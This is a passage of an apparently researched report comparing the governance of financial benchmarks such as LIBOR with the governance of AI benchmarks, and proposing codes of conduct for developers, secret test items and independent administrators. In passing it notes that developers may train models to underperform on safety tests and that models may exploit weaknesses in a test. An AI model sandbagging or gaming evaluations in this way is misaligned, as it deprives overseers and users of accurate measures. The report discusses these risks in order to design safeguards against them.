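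The calculation assumes that the manipulator pays for its own false trades, but an accomplice who takes the other side of a trade can return the money. In the currency scandal, dealers had client orders to carry out anyway, so the clients could bear much of the cost. A false trade can also push later prices in the same direction, which makes manipulation cheaper.

These exceptions have occurred. FCA reviewers noted in 2015 that misconduct had affected rates calculated by different methods, including LIBOR, the 4pm fix and the gold price. Basing a rate on real trades therefore makes some kinds of cheating expensive, but supervisors still have to look for collusion and misuse of client orders.

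### Why LIBOR ended anyway

By 2014 LIBOR had a new administrator, an oversight committee, a code of conduct and a regulator. In July 2017 the FCA's chief executive, Andrew Bailey, nevertheless announced that after 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit quotes. He acknowledged that the administrator and the banks had improved how they ran the rate. But banks now made very few of the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure.

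Bailey cited one currency and loan period for which about a dozen banks submitted quotes every working day, although together they made only 15 loans of a suitable size in all of 2016. The banks had to rely on judgement for nearly every quote, and many were uneasy about this after the fines. Basing the rate strictly on those 15 loans would not have helped, because one false loan could have set the rate for the day.

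Most LIBOR rates ended in their original form after 2021, and the main dollar rates followed in June 2023. The administrator calculated temporary versions by formula for some old contracts until September 2024. Markets moved mainly to overnight rates based on far more trading. The replacement for sterling is SONIA, which the Bank of England has run since 2018. Ysusi and colleagues report that the Bank's reforms increased the transactions SONIA is based on from less than £15 billion a day to an average of £50 billion. The firms they interviewed thought that manipulating it would take enormous volumes of trading.

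The new rates also measure something different. SONIA, for example, reflects only overnight loans, so lenders who wanted a measure of banks' longer-term borrowing costs lost it. The decision to replace LIBOR does not show that the new governance failed to prevent false quotes, because good governance can make a bank's estimate more honest but can't create the loans needed to check it.

### The Supreme Court's 2025 judgment

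In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo. A jury had convicted Hayes, who worked at UBS and Citigroup, in 2015 of conspiring to manipulate yen LIBOR. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Palombo, formerly of Barclays, was convicted in 2019 of conspiring to manipulate Euribor, a similar rate for the euro.

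The trial judges had told the juries that if a bank's trading interests influenced a quote, the quote could not in law be the bank's genuine answer. The Supreme Court ruled that whether a quote was genuine was a question of fact for the jury. A submitter might take a trader's wishes into account and still genuinely believe that the quote was a fair estimate. The convictions were unsafe because the judges' instructions had prevented the juries from deciding this question.

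The court said there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes. It did not find that he or Palombo had behaved honestly, or that banks were free to adjust their quotes to suit their traders. The Serious Fraud Office, which had prosecuted both men, decided not to seek a retrial. The judgment left the regulators' fines on the banks in place and did not concern the specific criminal offence that Britain created in 2013.

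The ruling affects how to read the LIBOR study. Gandhi and colleagues treated any link between a bank's interests and its quotes as a sign of manipulation, because the BBA's rules forbade it. The link they found still suggests that banks' interests influenced their quotes, but it can't show that a particular submitter gave a rate they did not believe. The study's finding on deterrence still stands, because the banks changed their behaviour years before Hayes's trial. The ruling may make future traders less afraid of prison, but there is no evidence on this yet.

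### How strong is the evidence for each arrangement?

These grades rate the evidence that an arrangement reduced manipulation. Cheaper trading counts only as indirect support. A low grade means that researchers have not isolated the arrangement's effect, so the arrangement may still work.

| Arrangement | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations and the threat of punishment | LIBOR quotes stopped following banks' interests before the rules changed; currency spreads narrowed after the press exposed collusion | Moderate |
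| A calculation that is costly to move | Theory and simulation support it; swap trading became cheaper, but supervision began on the same day | Strong in theory, weak as a measured effect |
| Codes of conduct and oversight committees | Most firms believed they helped; compulsory rules seemed to add little for the 4pm fix, where firms already followed similar ones | Weak |
| A new, independent administrator | Metals trading improved, but the auctions changed at about the same time | Very weak |
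| Weaker motives, such as delayed publication of quotes | None of these studies tests it | None |

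## Which of the financial rules can be carried over to AI benchmarks?

Most rules for financial benchmarks have a workable equivalent for AI benchmarks. The main exceptions are the rules that favour public data and stable methods, because developers can train models on published test items, and a test that is hard today may be too easy next year. Even the rules that carry over may achieve little, because there is only weak evidence that codes of conduct and oversight committees reduced manipulation in finance.

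Two papers that propose AI benchmark reforms draw comparisons with finance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that governments should fund AI testing as a public good, like standards laboratories, drug testing and financial auditing. *Benchmarking is Broken* likens unchecked AI claims to a financial market without credible oversight from agencies such as Moody's, though its main model is the supervised school or bar exam. Moody's is an awkward example because the companies that issue bonds pay it to rate them. Neither paper tests a finance-style regime on real AI benchmarks. A direct test might compare how far models' scores drop on fresh items before and after an administrator adopts such rules.

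### The rules one by one

| Financial rule | Equivalent for an AI benchmark | Threat it addresses | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent administrator | A body outside the developers chooses the items, runs the tests and publishes the results | Developers' control of items, harness and publication | Well, if the body really controls these stages |
| Conflict controls | Disclosure of funding, ownership and access to items; no pay linked to any model's score | Influence through money | Well |
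| Oversight committee | Users, researchers and a minority of developers review changes to items, weights and scoring | Technical changes that favour one developer | Partly, because independent experts are scarce |
| Code of conduct for submitters | Written duties for developers that enter a model | Selective publication, substituted models, training on items | Well for versions and runs, poorly for training data |
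| Published method | Public harness, computing budget and scoring rules | Hidden choices of test conditions | Well, except that live items must stay secret |
| Audit trail | Stored prompts, answers, settings, scores and failed runs | Missing runs and altered scores | Very well |
| Complaints | Staff who did not make the disputed decision review it; corrections apply to every model | Faulty items and one-sided corrections | Partly, because outsiders cannot see secret items |
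| Retirement of a benchmark | Criteria, set in advance, for replacing items or ending the test | Scores from tests that are too easy or have leaked | Only after major changes |

An independent administrator has less power in AI than in finance. Only one organisation could publish LIBOR, but anyone can download a public AI benchmark, run it and announce a score. An AI administrator has real control only if it keeps the items secret or decides who may use the benchmark's name. Several bodies may also share the work, for example when a research institute writes the items and a company runs the test. IOSCO holds the administrator of a financial benchmark responsible for its contractors. The same rule in AI would give users one body to hold accountable for a score.

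The controls on conflicts of interest need few changes. An administrator can disclose which developers fund it, own part of it or can read its items, but it also has to restrict developers' access to the items and solutions. If Epoch AI had named OpenAI as FrontierMath's sponsor from the start, the contributors could have made an informed choice, but OpenAI would still have had most of the solutions.

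An oversight committee would be most useful for decisions that look technical. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that an administrator can benefit a developer without changing a score, by adding items that suit the developer's models, giving those items more weight, or retiring items that the models fail. A committee could review such changes before they take effect. But the paper claims that most organisations behind the leading benchmarks have ties of employment, funding or access to the developers they test, so independent members may be hard to find. Developers should at least be a minority on the committee, because the one that oversaw LIBOR depended heavily on the banks it was supposed to police. *Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a board with rotating members from several institutions. The board would publish statistics on each test's topics and difficulty, which outsiders could check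 without seeing the items.

AI benchmark administrators can keep better records than LIBOR's administrators did. A bank's quote rested partly on private judgement, whereas a computer can store every prompt, answer and setting, and an auditor can use the log to look for missing runs or repeat the scoring. Many administrators have made little use of this advantage. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate, though some may have improved since.

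Reuel and colleagues also recommend a feedback channel and a named contact for each benchmark. IOSCO's rule on complaints is stricter because it requires an impartial investigation. An AI administrator would also need a rule requiring it to rescore every model after correcting an item. Developers cannot complain about items they have never seen, so an outside expert would have to check a sample of them in confidence.

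### A code of conduct for developers

A short code for a developer entering a model could read:

1. **Register every variant** with the administrator before its first test, including variants that may never be released.
2. **Name the exact version** tested, with its tools and settings, and state whether customers can use it.
3. **Declare training exposure.** State whether test items, close copies of them or data from the same source went into training, and whether staff used the benchmark to choose between designs.
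4. **Log every run**, including failed and abandoned ones, and give the log to the administrator. Publish all results for a released model.
5. **Make an equal effort on safety tests.** Record the time, tools and computing spent on bringing out dangerous abilities, and on bringing out the abilities used in marketing.
6. **Enter every major release**, including those likely to score badly.
7. **Confirm compliance every year**, over the signature of a named senior manager, and accept that the administrator will remove scores after a serious breach.

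Points 1 and 4 address selective publication. A developer has to register each variant before testing it, because otherwise it could leave out the ones that did badly. The administrator could keep the logs of unreleased models private and publish only how many models were tested. Private testing could then continue, and readers would still know whether a rating was the best of two or the best of 27. A log could still be incomplete, because a developer can run a public benchmark on its own computers as often as it likes. Only an administrator that controls the items or runs the tests can tell whether a log is complete.

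The second point would have shown that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was not the one Meta released. The administrator can check an open model by comparing the tested files with the public ones. If the model is closed, the administrator has to retest it after release and compare the scores, which is a rougher check.

Point 3 is the hardest to enforce. Outsiders rarely see training data, and the developer itself may not know what is in it. *Benchmarking is Broken* cites audits that reported over 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly filled in masked answers from the knowledge test MMLU 57% of the time, well above chance. These figures do not show cheating, because copies of public tests are all over the web. A developer might honestly have to declare that it doesn't know whether its training data included a test. Point 3 includes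 the question about choosing between designs because OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath did not cover that use.

The fifth point covers tests on which a developer may prefer a low score. An auditor could use the records to spot a half-hearted effort, but not to tell whether the developer had trained the model to underperform.

IOSCO discourages submissions from a bank's trading staff, and AI administrators could similarly ask developers to keep the people who train models away from live test items. This would rely on the developer's internal controls, as it does with banks.

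### Where the comparison strains

LIBOR banks reported estimates of what a hypothetical loan would cost, and nobody could rerun those estimates. An AI developer submits the model itself for the administrator to measure. This makes the administrator's job easier in one way, because it can rerun the test.

But cheating is harder to define for AI benchmarks. A false quote did not change a bank's real borrowing costs, whereas training changes the model. If a developer trains on thousands of mathematics problems similar to those in a benchmark, its model may become better at mathematics in general, at that style of problem in particular, or both. A code can forbid training on the test items, but it can hardly forbid practising the skill the test is meant to measure. Models may also exploit weaknesses in a test without any instruction from the developer, and a code for submitters does little to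 prevent this.

AI scores also have no market price to check them against. FCA researchers could judge the reformed ICE Swap Rate by how close it came to market prices, but there is no such measure of a model's true ability in mathematics. A good way for an administrator to check for memorisation is to write new items and see whether the score falls. But if the old and new items share a flaw, the two scores will agree and both will be misleading.

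The rules on ending a financial benchmark need the most rewriting. LIBOR lasted for decades, and IOSCO wanted changes to be slow and well announced because existing contracts depended on the rates. AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, models surpassed the human score on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its introduction. More recently, OpenAI's models went in about a year from solving about a sixth of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 to solving nearly all of those in a corrected version.

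Administrators of AI benchmarks therefore have to retire tests routinely. An administrator could announce in advance that it will replace a test when the leading scores come within the margin of error of the maximum, or when it finds the test's items in training data. IOSCO's advice to run old and new versions side by side would still be useful, because testing the same models on both shows how the two scales relate. There is little guidance on retirement. Reuel and colleagues include no criteria for this stage because they could not assess how administrators retire benchmarks that are still active.

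Replacing test items often is expensive because hard items need expert writers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* uses data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that hires people for AI training and evaluation. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. These figures are consistent with hard items being expensive, but they cover training work as well as test writing.

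### Secret items, open procedure

Financial regulators generally want more openness about the data behind a rate. Publishing a test item may make it useless, whereas publishing yesterday's trades does not make today's less informative. To resolve this conflict, *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that the administrator hide the live items but disclose its procedure, including who governs the benchmark, how it selects item writers, how it checks for contamination and when it retires items.

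The argument starts with how much a single item helps to tell leading models apart:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because an item that all models solve, or that none solve, cannot distinguish between models. Exposure, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers have been able to prepare for the item. An item with an exposure of 0.4 loses 40% of its power to distinguish models.

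Adding up the items, with more important ones counting for more, gives the benchmark's validity, B. In simplified form, validity changes from one period to the next as follows:

B(next) = (1 − δ) × B(now) + A

δ is the share of validity lost in each period. It grows as models improve and as developers learn more about the items. The renewal term, A, is the validity that new items add. It grows with investment, access to experts and the administrator's accountability, which depends on open procedures and independence from developers.

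To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a benchmark's validity starts at 100. With secret items and an open, independent administrator, it loses 20% of its validity each year and gains 15 points. Validity is 95 after one year and eventually settles at 15 / 0.2, or 75. If publishing the items raises the annual loss to 50%, validity settles at 30. If the items stay secret but a closed or dependent administrator adds only 10 points a year, it settles at 50. In practice, validity would not settle while models kept improving, because the loss rate δ would keep rising.

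The paper's conclusion that independence raises validity comes from a theoretical model. It follows directly from the model's assumptions that independence improves accountability and that accountability improves new items. The paper does not estimate the size of any of these effects. It also uses "validity" more narrowly than usual, to mean how precisely a test separates leading AI models. A separate term covers systematic errors, such as testing the wrong skill.

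Two of the paper's assumptions are questionable. In its equations, publishing items can only reduce validity, but publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, and many of FrontierMath's secret problems needed correction. The paper also counts preparation for a benchmark's format and scoring rule as exposure, yet it assumes that exposure depends only on whether the items are public. Developers can learn the format and scoring rule from a detailed account of the method and prepare for them, so publishing the procedure can do some of the same damage as publishing the items.

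Even so, the main recommendation seems sound, because a developer that knows the scoring rule still has to answer unseen questions, and outsiders need the rule to interpret the score.

### PeerBench

*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes PeerBench, a platform that keeps tests secret at first and publishes them later. A contributor writes a private test and a program that scores it. The platform records a hash of both, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed either one. It then schedules the test to run once on each registered model. At least three reviewers see small random parts of the test as images and rate its quality from −1 to 2. As new tests arrive, the platform retires the weakest or oldest and publishes them with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. Retired tests never count towards the scores of later models.

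As with Wheatley's proposed delay in publishing LIBOR quotes, outsiders may discover a problem only after people have relied on the result.

Contributors and reviewers put down a deposit that they can lose for misconduct. How much a test counts depends on its quality and its author's reputation:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × reputation

Reputation counts for at most 2, and the platform treats negative weights as zero. A mediocre test (quality 0) from a contributor with the highest reputation has a weight of 0.6, almost as much as the 0.7 of a good test (quality 1) from someone with no reputation. The paper presents the formula as open to change. The reviewers' incentives may be a bigger problem. Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus and can see the ratings already submitted for the same test, so their safest strategy is to copy those ratings.

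The prototype also does not meet the paper's principle of sealed execution, which would require every model to run in the same closed environment. Developers connect their models from outside, and the platform sends them the questions. A developer could save these questions and train its next model on them. According to the paper, a new model's first score may therefore be too high, but it should become fair once all the tests that existed before the model arrived have been retired.

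The paper's fairest alternative is to test all models at the same time on new items and then discard them. But developers would have to wait for the next test date, and models from different rounds would be hard to compare. The planned platform would combine simultaneous testing with immediate testing, but the prototype prioritizes immediate testing.

PeerBench has a working website, which shows that people can build such a system. The paper's argument that it would reduce contamination or collusion is based on the platform's design. The platform could test this by comparing models' scores on live tests with their scores on equally difficult tests that it had never sent to any developer.

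### Contracts that pay out on AI rankings

Some AI rankings already determine payments. Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events, sells contracts that pay $1 if a chosen model leads Arena's ranking on a given date. *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for one such contract, uses the ranking at 10 am Eastern time and ignores later revisions. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* offered customers a weekly version in March 2026. Another Kalshi contract pays if a company has the top model on any day before a deadline, so a brief lucky lead is enough.

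Trading on Kalshi over which company would have the best AI at the end of 2026 had passed $8.7 million by 14 August, according to Lance's *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Volume on Polymarket, a rival exchange, varies widely. Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january*, a copy of a Polymarket listing, gives $29.0 million for January 2026, while its *which company has best ai model end of november* gives $7.5 million for November 2025. Volume counts every trade over a contract's life, so it does not show how much money depended on the final ranking. Of the January volume, $7.5 million was on Meituan, a Chinese company that did not win.

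The contracts require more precision than the ratings have. Under *TOPMODEL*, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above its own. If several models tie for first place, the one with the highest score wins. In the table for 16–22 November 2026 in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 (±10) and its Gemini 4 Argon 1520 (±5). These two and at least one other Google model would tie for first, and Carbon would win by seven points, only about 1.2 times the lead's standard error.

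Carbon's rating was based on 4,262 votes. If it had won about half its battles, roughly 90 extra votes against it would have erased its lead. Casting a vote is free, as submitting a false LIBOR quote was. But voting is blind, so a cheat would have to recognise Carbon's answers and be shown them often enough to cast those votes.

The possible profit is also far smaller than it was with LIBOR. Kalshi sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader for each outcome. In American futures markets, such a level is normally the point at which an exchange may question a trader, rather than a strict limit. The publicity from leading Arena is probably worth much more to a developer than such a bet.

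Inside information may be a more practical problem. According to Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, one Arena contract bans trading by employees of the ranking's administrator and by anyone with important non-public information. The second ban may well cover the staff of developers that test private variants on Arena, because those developers see ratings that the public cannot.

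Similar contracts exist for tests with fixed answers. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Kalshi contract on the LiveBench coding average. LiveBench's administrator regularly rewrites the questions to prevent memorisation. In August, Claude Fable 5 led an OpenAI model by 85.99 to 83.94. Revisions after the deadline do not count for this contract either, so if the administrator later found a faulty question, it could correct the score but not the payments.

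Under the EU's 2016 regulation, a financial benchmark is, in outline, a published figure that someone regularly calculates from prices, surveys or other values. It must also determine what is payable under a financial instrument or a consumer credit agreement, or measure an investment fund's performance. Arena's ratings plausibly meet the first part of this definition, because Arena publishes them, updates them regularly and calculates them by formula from votes, which resemble a survey.

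The second part depends on the contract. The EU rules cover instruments traded on European markets, but Kalshi is American, and some countries treat bets on events as gambling. If a regulated European exchange listed a similar contract as a financial instrument, Arena's ranking could meet the definition even if Arena worked exactly as it does now. Most of the EU's requirements would probably still not apply, because the usual threshold is €50 billion, several thousand times the amount traded on Kalshi's end-of-year contract by August.

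## What has happened when outside bodies ran computing and AI tests?

Outside administrators have caught large technology companies breaking their rules and have corrected the public record, but usually months or years late. The typical sanction was a note beside a score or a request to stay away. The oldest of these administrators test computer hardware and databases, where companies advertised speed records long before modern AI.

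### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit consortium whose members include most large hardware makers. Its SPEC CPU 2017 test contains 43 programs adapted from real applications. A computer maker runs them on its own machine and reports how long they take. The result depends on both the processor and the compiler, which translates the programs into instructions for the processor.

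SPEC's run and reporting rules (2020) require testers to disclose every setting that affects performance. Testers run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower run, so they can't pick the fastest. Customers must be able to obtain the same components and get roughly the same result. A similar availability rule for AI would have excluded the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Arena.

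Under Rule 1.4, which concerns tuning for the test, any technique that speeds up the SPEC programs must also speed up a wider class of software. SPEC concedes that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate improvement that happens to help its programs from one aimed only at them.

In February 2024 SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 results from computers with Intel processors. According to the note, Intel's compiler sped up one SPEC program with an optimization based on prior knowledge of that program and its data (quoted in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* cites an estimate that this could raise the overall score for integer calculations by 9%.

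The overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' speeds, so for one program to raise it by 9% on its own, that program would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰).

SPEC did not explain in its note how it found the problem. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* credits an internal audit, but SPEC has not confirmed this. Most of the affected results date from 2022, so they stood for one to two years. By the time SPEC acted, Intel had released newer compilers, and ServeTheHome found no such note on the newer results it checked.

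SPEC left the results in its database "for historical reference", although news reports called them invalidated, and refused to publish new ones that used the same optimisation. The note also appears on results from companies that had only used Intel's compiler, including a result for a Dell server. Responsibility is similarly divided in AI, where a company that hosts an open model may not know how the developer trained it.

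SPEC reviews results before publishing them, and its reviewers had approved all 2,600. The same hidden compiler feature affected every result, so this was one failure repeated many times. But it shows that experts can have a full list of settings and still miss what a piece of software does.

SPEC states in its rules that it assumes testers are honest, and it does not employ independent auditors for this test. Testers may also publish results elsewhere without review, but any SPEC member can then demand the raw files, which the tester must supply within ten working days. Rivals can publicly cite what they find, for instance that a record-breaking machine needed twice as many chips as their own.

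SPEC also keeps a public list of rule-breaking results for some of its graphics tests, called the *Non-Compliant Results History*. It includes a Hewlett-Packard workstation from 2004 and marks results that companies declared non-compliant themselves, as IBM did in 2002. A similar list for AI tests would help readers see which scores had broken the rules and whether the developers had reported the problem themselves.

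### Database tests and required auditors

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a consortium of hardware and database companies, relies less on trust. In 1991, after disputes about misleading claims, it adopted rules on the fair use of its results, and in 1993 it created a group of certified auditors.

Under TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, an old set of rules for a database test called TPC-D, a certified auditor had to review each result, and the company had to file a full report with the TPC before announcing the result. For the next 60 days, any member company could challenge the result. A technical board ruled on challenges, and the members confirmed its decisions. The TPC has also ordered companies to retract claims and fined some of them for major violations.

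The auditor sees a result before the public does, so buyers should be less likely to rely on a wrong one. This doesn't help if a company skips the official process. In June 2020 the chip maker Nvidia announced that its computers had run a TPC data-analysis test up to 37 times as fast as the previous record holder. In January 2021, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021), the TPC accused Nvidia of altering the test and never submitting official results.

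Nvidia had published the claim, so the TPC needed little or no investigation to find it, but seven months passed before the public accusation. Nvidia denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results. A company of Nvidia's size can easily afford to enter officially. The TPC charges $500 to $2,500 to file a result, though preparing one costs much more.

AI administrators that publish their items can likewise object only after a developer has announced a score.

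### ImageNet and Baidu

ImageNet's yearly challenge tested whether programs could name the objects in photographs. Researchers could see the test photographs but not the correct labels. They sent their programs' guesses to a server, which returned a score. A team that used the server often enough could learn which changes raised its score on those particular photographs, so the organisers allowed only two submissions a week.

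A team from the Chinese search company Baidu broke this limit. The ImageNet organisers (2015) announced on 2 June that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit allowed about 48 over the whole period.

Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, and BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* gives rates of 4.8% to 4.94% for its rivals Google and Microsoft. The method used earlier for Arena gives a rough estimate of how much luck could have contributed. With 100,000 test photographs, one score has a standard error of about 0.066 percentage points. If all the submissions were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 48 would look about 0.15 points better than it was, and the best of 200 about 0.18 points.

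Breaking the limit therefore improved Baidu's result by at most a few hundredths of a point through luck. The real gain was probably smaller, because similar programs make many of the same mistakes on the same photographs. The organisers also worried that Baidu could have used the scores to choose which methods to develop further. This may have helped more than luck did, but nobody can calculate the gain without knowing what the team changed after each score. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised the same concern a decade later.

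The ImageNet organisers noticed the pattern on 14 May, more than five months after it began, and contacted the team three days later. On 19 May they posted a notice that did not name the team but promised to monitor the server more closely. On 22 May, after consulting senior researchers, they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's. They publicly named Baidu on 2 June.

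The organisers "requested" that Baidu stay away from the server and the challenge for twelve months, though many reports described the sanction as a ban. The request covered all the challenge's tasks because they shared some data.

Baidu imposed the harshest penalty itself. It first called the breach an honest mistake, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*, but later dismissed a team leader, Ren Wu, after finding that he had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu had signed the team's apology but told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

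### MLPerf's review by competitors

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, tries to catch errors before publication. Its MLPerf tests measure how fast hardware can train AI models or run finished ones. The submitters, mostly companies that sell chips, servers or cloud computing, run the tests on their own machines. In the "closed" division, they must use the same AI model and reach a set accuracy, so nobody can gain speed by making the model worse. An "open" division allows other models, but its results are harder to compare.

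Submitters hand in their results, code and logs by a common deadline. Over the next few weeks they inspect one another's work and file objections. A committee of participants decides how to resolve the objections, and a submitter may have to correct or withdraw a result.

In the first round of the test for finished models, in 2019, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results. Some systems had missed their accuracy targets or responded too slowly, and some submitters had reported details incorrectly. The organisers published 166 of the results.

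MLPerf also requires technical checks for this test, such as checking whether a system has stored the answers to repeated questions. In each round it can audit up to two submissions, one drawn at random and one that the reviewers choose. A company that announces a score outside the official process must label it as unverified.

Competitors are motivated reviewers, and they know where to look for tricks because they build similar systems. They also see the evidence before the public sees the score, which avoids the long delay in the Intel case. But the review is confidential, so outsiders learn little about withdrawn results. A reader of the published table can't tell a company that submitted ten sound results from one that submitted fifteen and withdrew five.

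### Is a consortium of the tested companies independent?

MLCommons uses a different method for AILuminate, a safety benchmark it launched in December 2024. It sends a chatbot prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate, and uses a group of AI models to check whether each reply breaks its standards. The first English version had 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for official testing.

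Each system receives a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most grades depend on how often a system gives unacceptable replies compared with a reference built from open models. Developers accept terms on the integrity of the test and on how they may advertise a grade. These terms give an administrator more power than it has over a test that anyone can download, because a developer that breaks them could lose its official grade.

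The companies that fund MLCommons through membership fees include AI developers and their suppliers. Staff from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others worked on its AILuminate benchmark alongside academics and civil-society groups. No single developer controls the result, but the industry strongly influences the rules.

How much this matters depends on what the members are competing over. In MLPerf, an unfairly high score for one chip maker hurts the others, so each has a reason to expose its rivals. But with safety grades, every developer benefits from a lenient standard. They could all receive a "Good" without losing sales to one another, so they would have little reason to object to each other's grades.

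The trade association that ran LIBOR had a similar weakness, since the banks on its committee shared an interest in light supervision. There is no evidence that MLCommons' members have lowered AILuminate's standards. The danger is in decisions about hazards, thresholds and the reference system, which affect every grade at once. People from outside the industry would be most useful on those decisions, while rivals can do much of the checking of individual speed results.

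### How ARC Prize verifies scores

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, runs the tests itself and divides its items into three sets. Anyone can use the public items. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" items to test the leading commercial models and the fully private ones for a competition with cash prizes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the semi-private and fully private sets for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, have 120 items each.

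The middle set is only semi-private because staff have to send its items to the developers' servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some items may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. The best-protected items never go to the leading closed models, so the most closely watched scores come from the semi-private set, which is less secure.

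ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private items to look for leaks. According to the policy, a narrowing gap can be a warning sign. That makes sense where the public items are easier, as in ARC-AGI-1, because a leak would raise scores on the harder semi-private items. But ARC Prize describes the public items in ARC-AGI-3 as harder, so a leak of semi-private items there should widen the gap.

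When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it publishes the score within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors cannot delay it further. No deadline applies if the developer never releases the model, so a developer could in principle have several versions tested and release only the best, as on Arena. However, ARC Prize's policy warns developers not to use its tests to improve their models.

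ARC Prize's co-founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, paid for all of its work in 2024. When it launched its verification programme, ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs and promised that they would not influence scores. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in a developer, such as shares or a job offer, and stay out of decisions about its models. A panel of outside academics reviews the policy, but not each result.

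ARC Prize's policy rules out any special influence for sponsors over future benchmarks. An early-2025 fundraising page, published before the labs' donations were announced, had told donors that some of them might join advisory groups on the criteria for new benchmarks, and that large contributors might be invited onto ARC Prize's board. There is no sign that a developer took up such a role. The later policy is better for an administrator.

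Testing is expensive enough that it matters who pays. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is supposed to show only systems that cost less than that. Yet the twelve runs it published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, or roughly $359,000 in total at retail prices. The policy allows developers to donate computing credits if ARC Prize discloses them, but the Astra results do not show who paid. ARC Prize had good reason to test such an important model, but an administrator that ignores its own cap should explain when it will make further exceptions.

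### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer moves. Since it has to learn during the game, its score depends heavily on what the harness allows it to remember.

In July 2026 OpenAI complained about this part of the test in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and the other to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth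 as much.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score. But the settings were not designed specially for the test, and Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would rule out a harness built for the benchmark but allow general settings that are open to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable as long as the administrator clearly reported the settings and the cost.

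That article's headline comparison also mixed scores from two sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an official score, which ARC Prize calculates from the semi-private games.

ARC Prize tested Astra in September 2026 using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

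| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six and come from different effort levels. When effort levels match, the gap between the harnesses is 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the right-hand column may be due to chance, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be.

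A customer who uses OpenAI's memory tools will care more about the second score, but it cannot be compared with a rival model's score in the Standard harness. Astra's score for that comparison is 62.7%, still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

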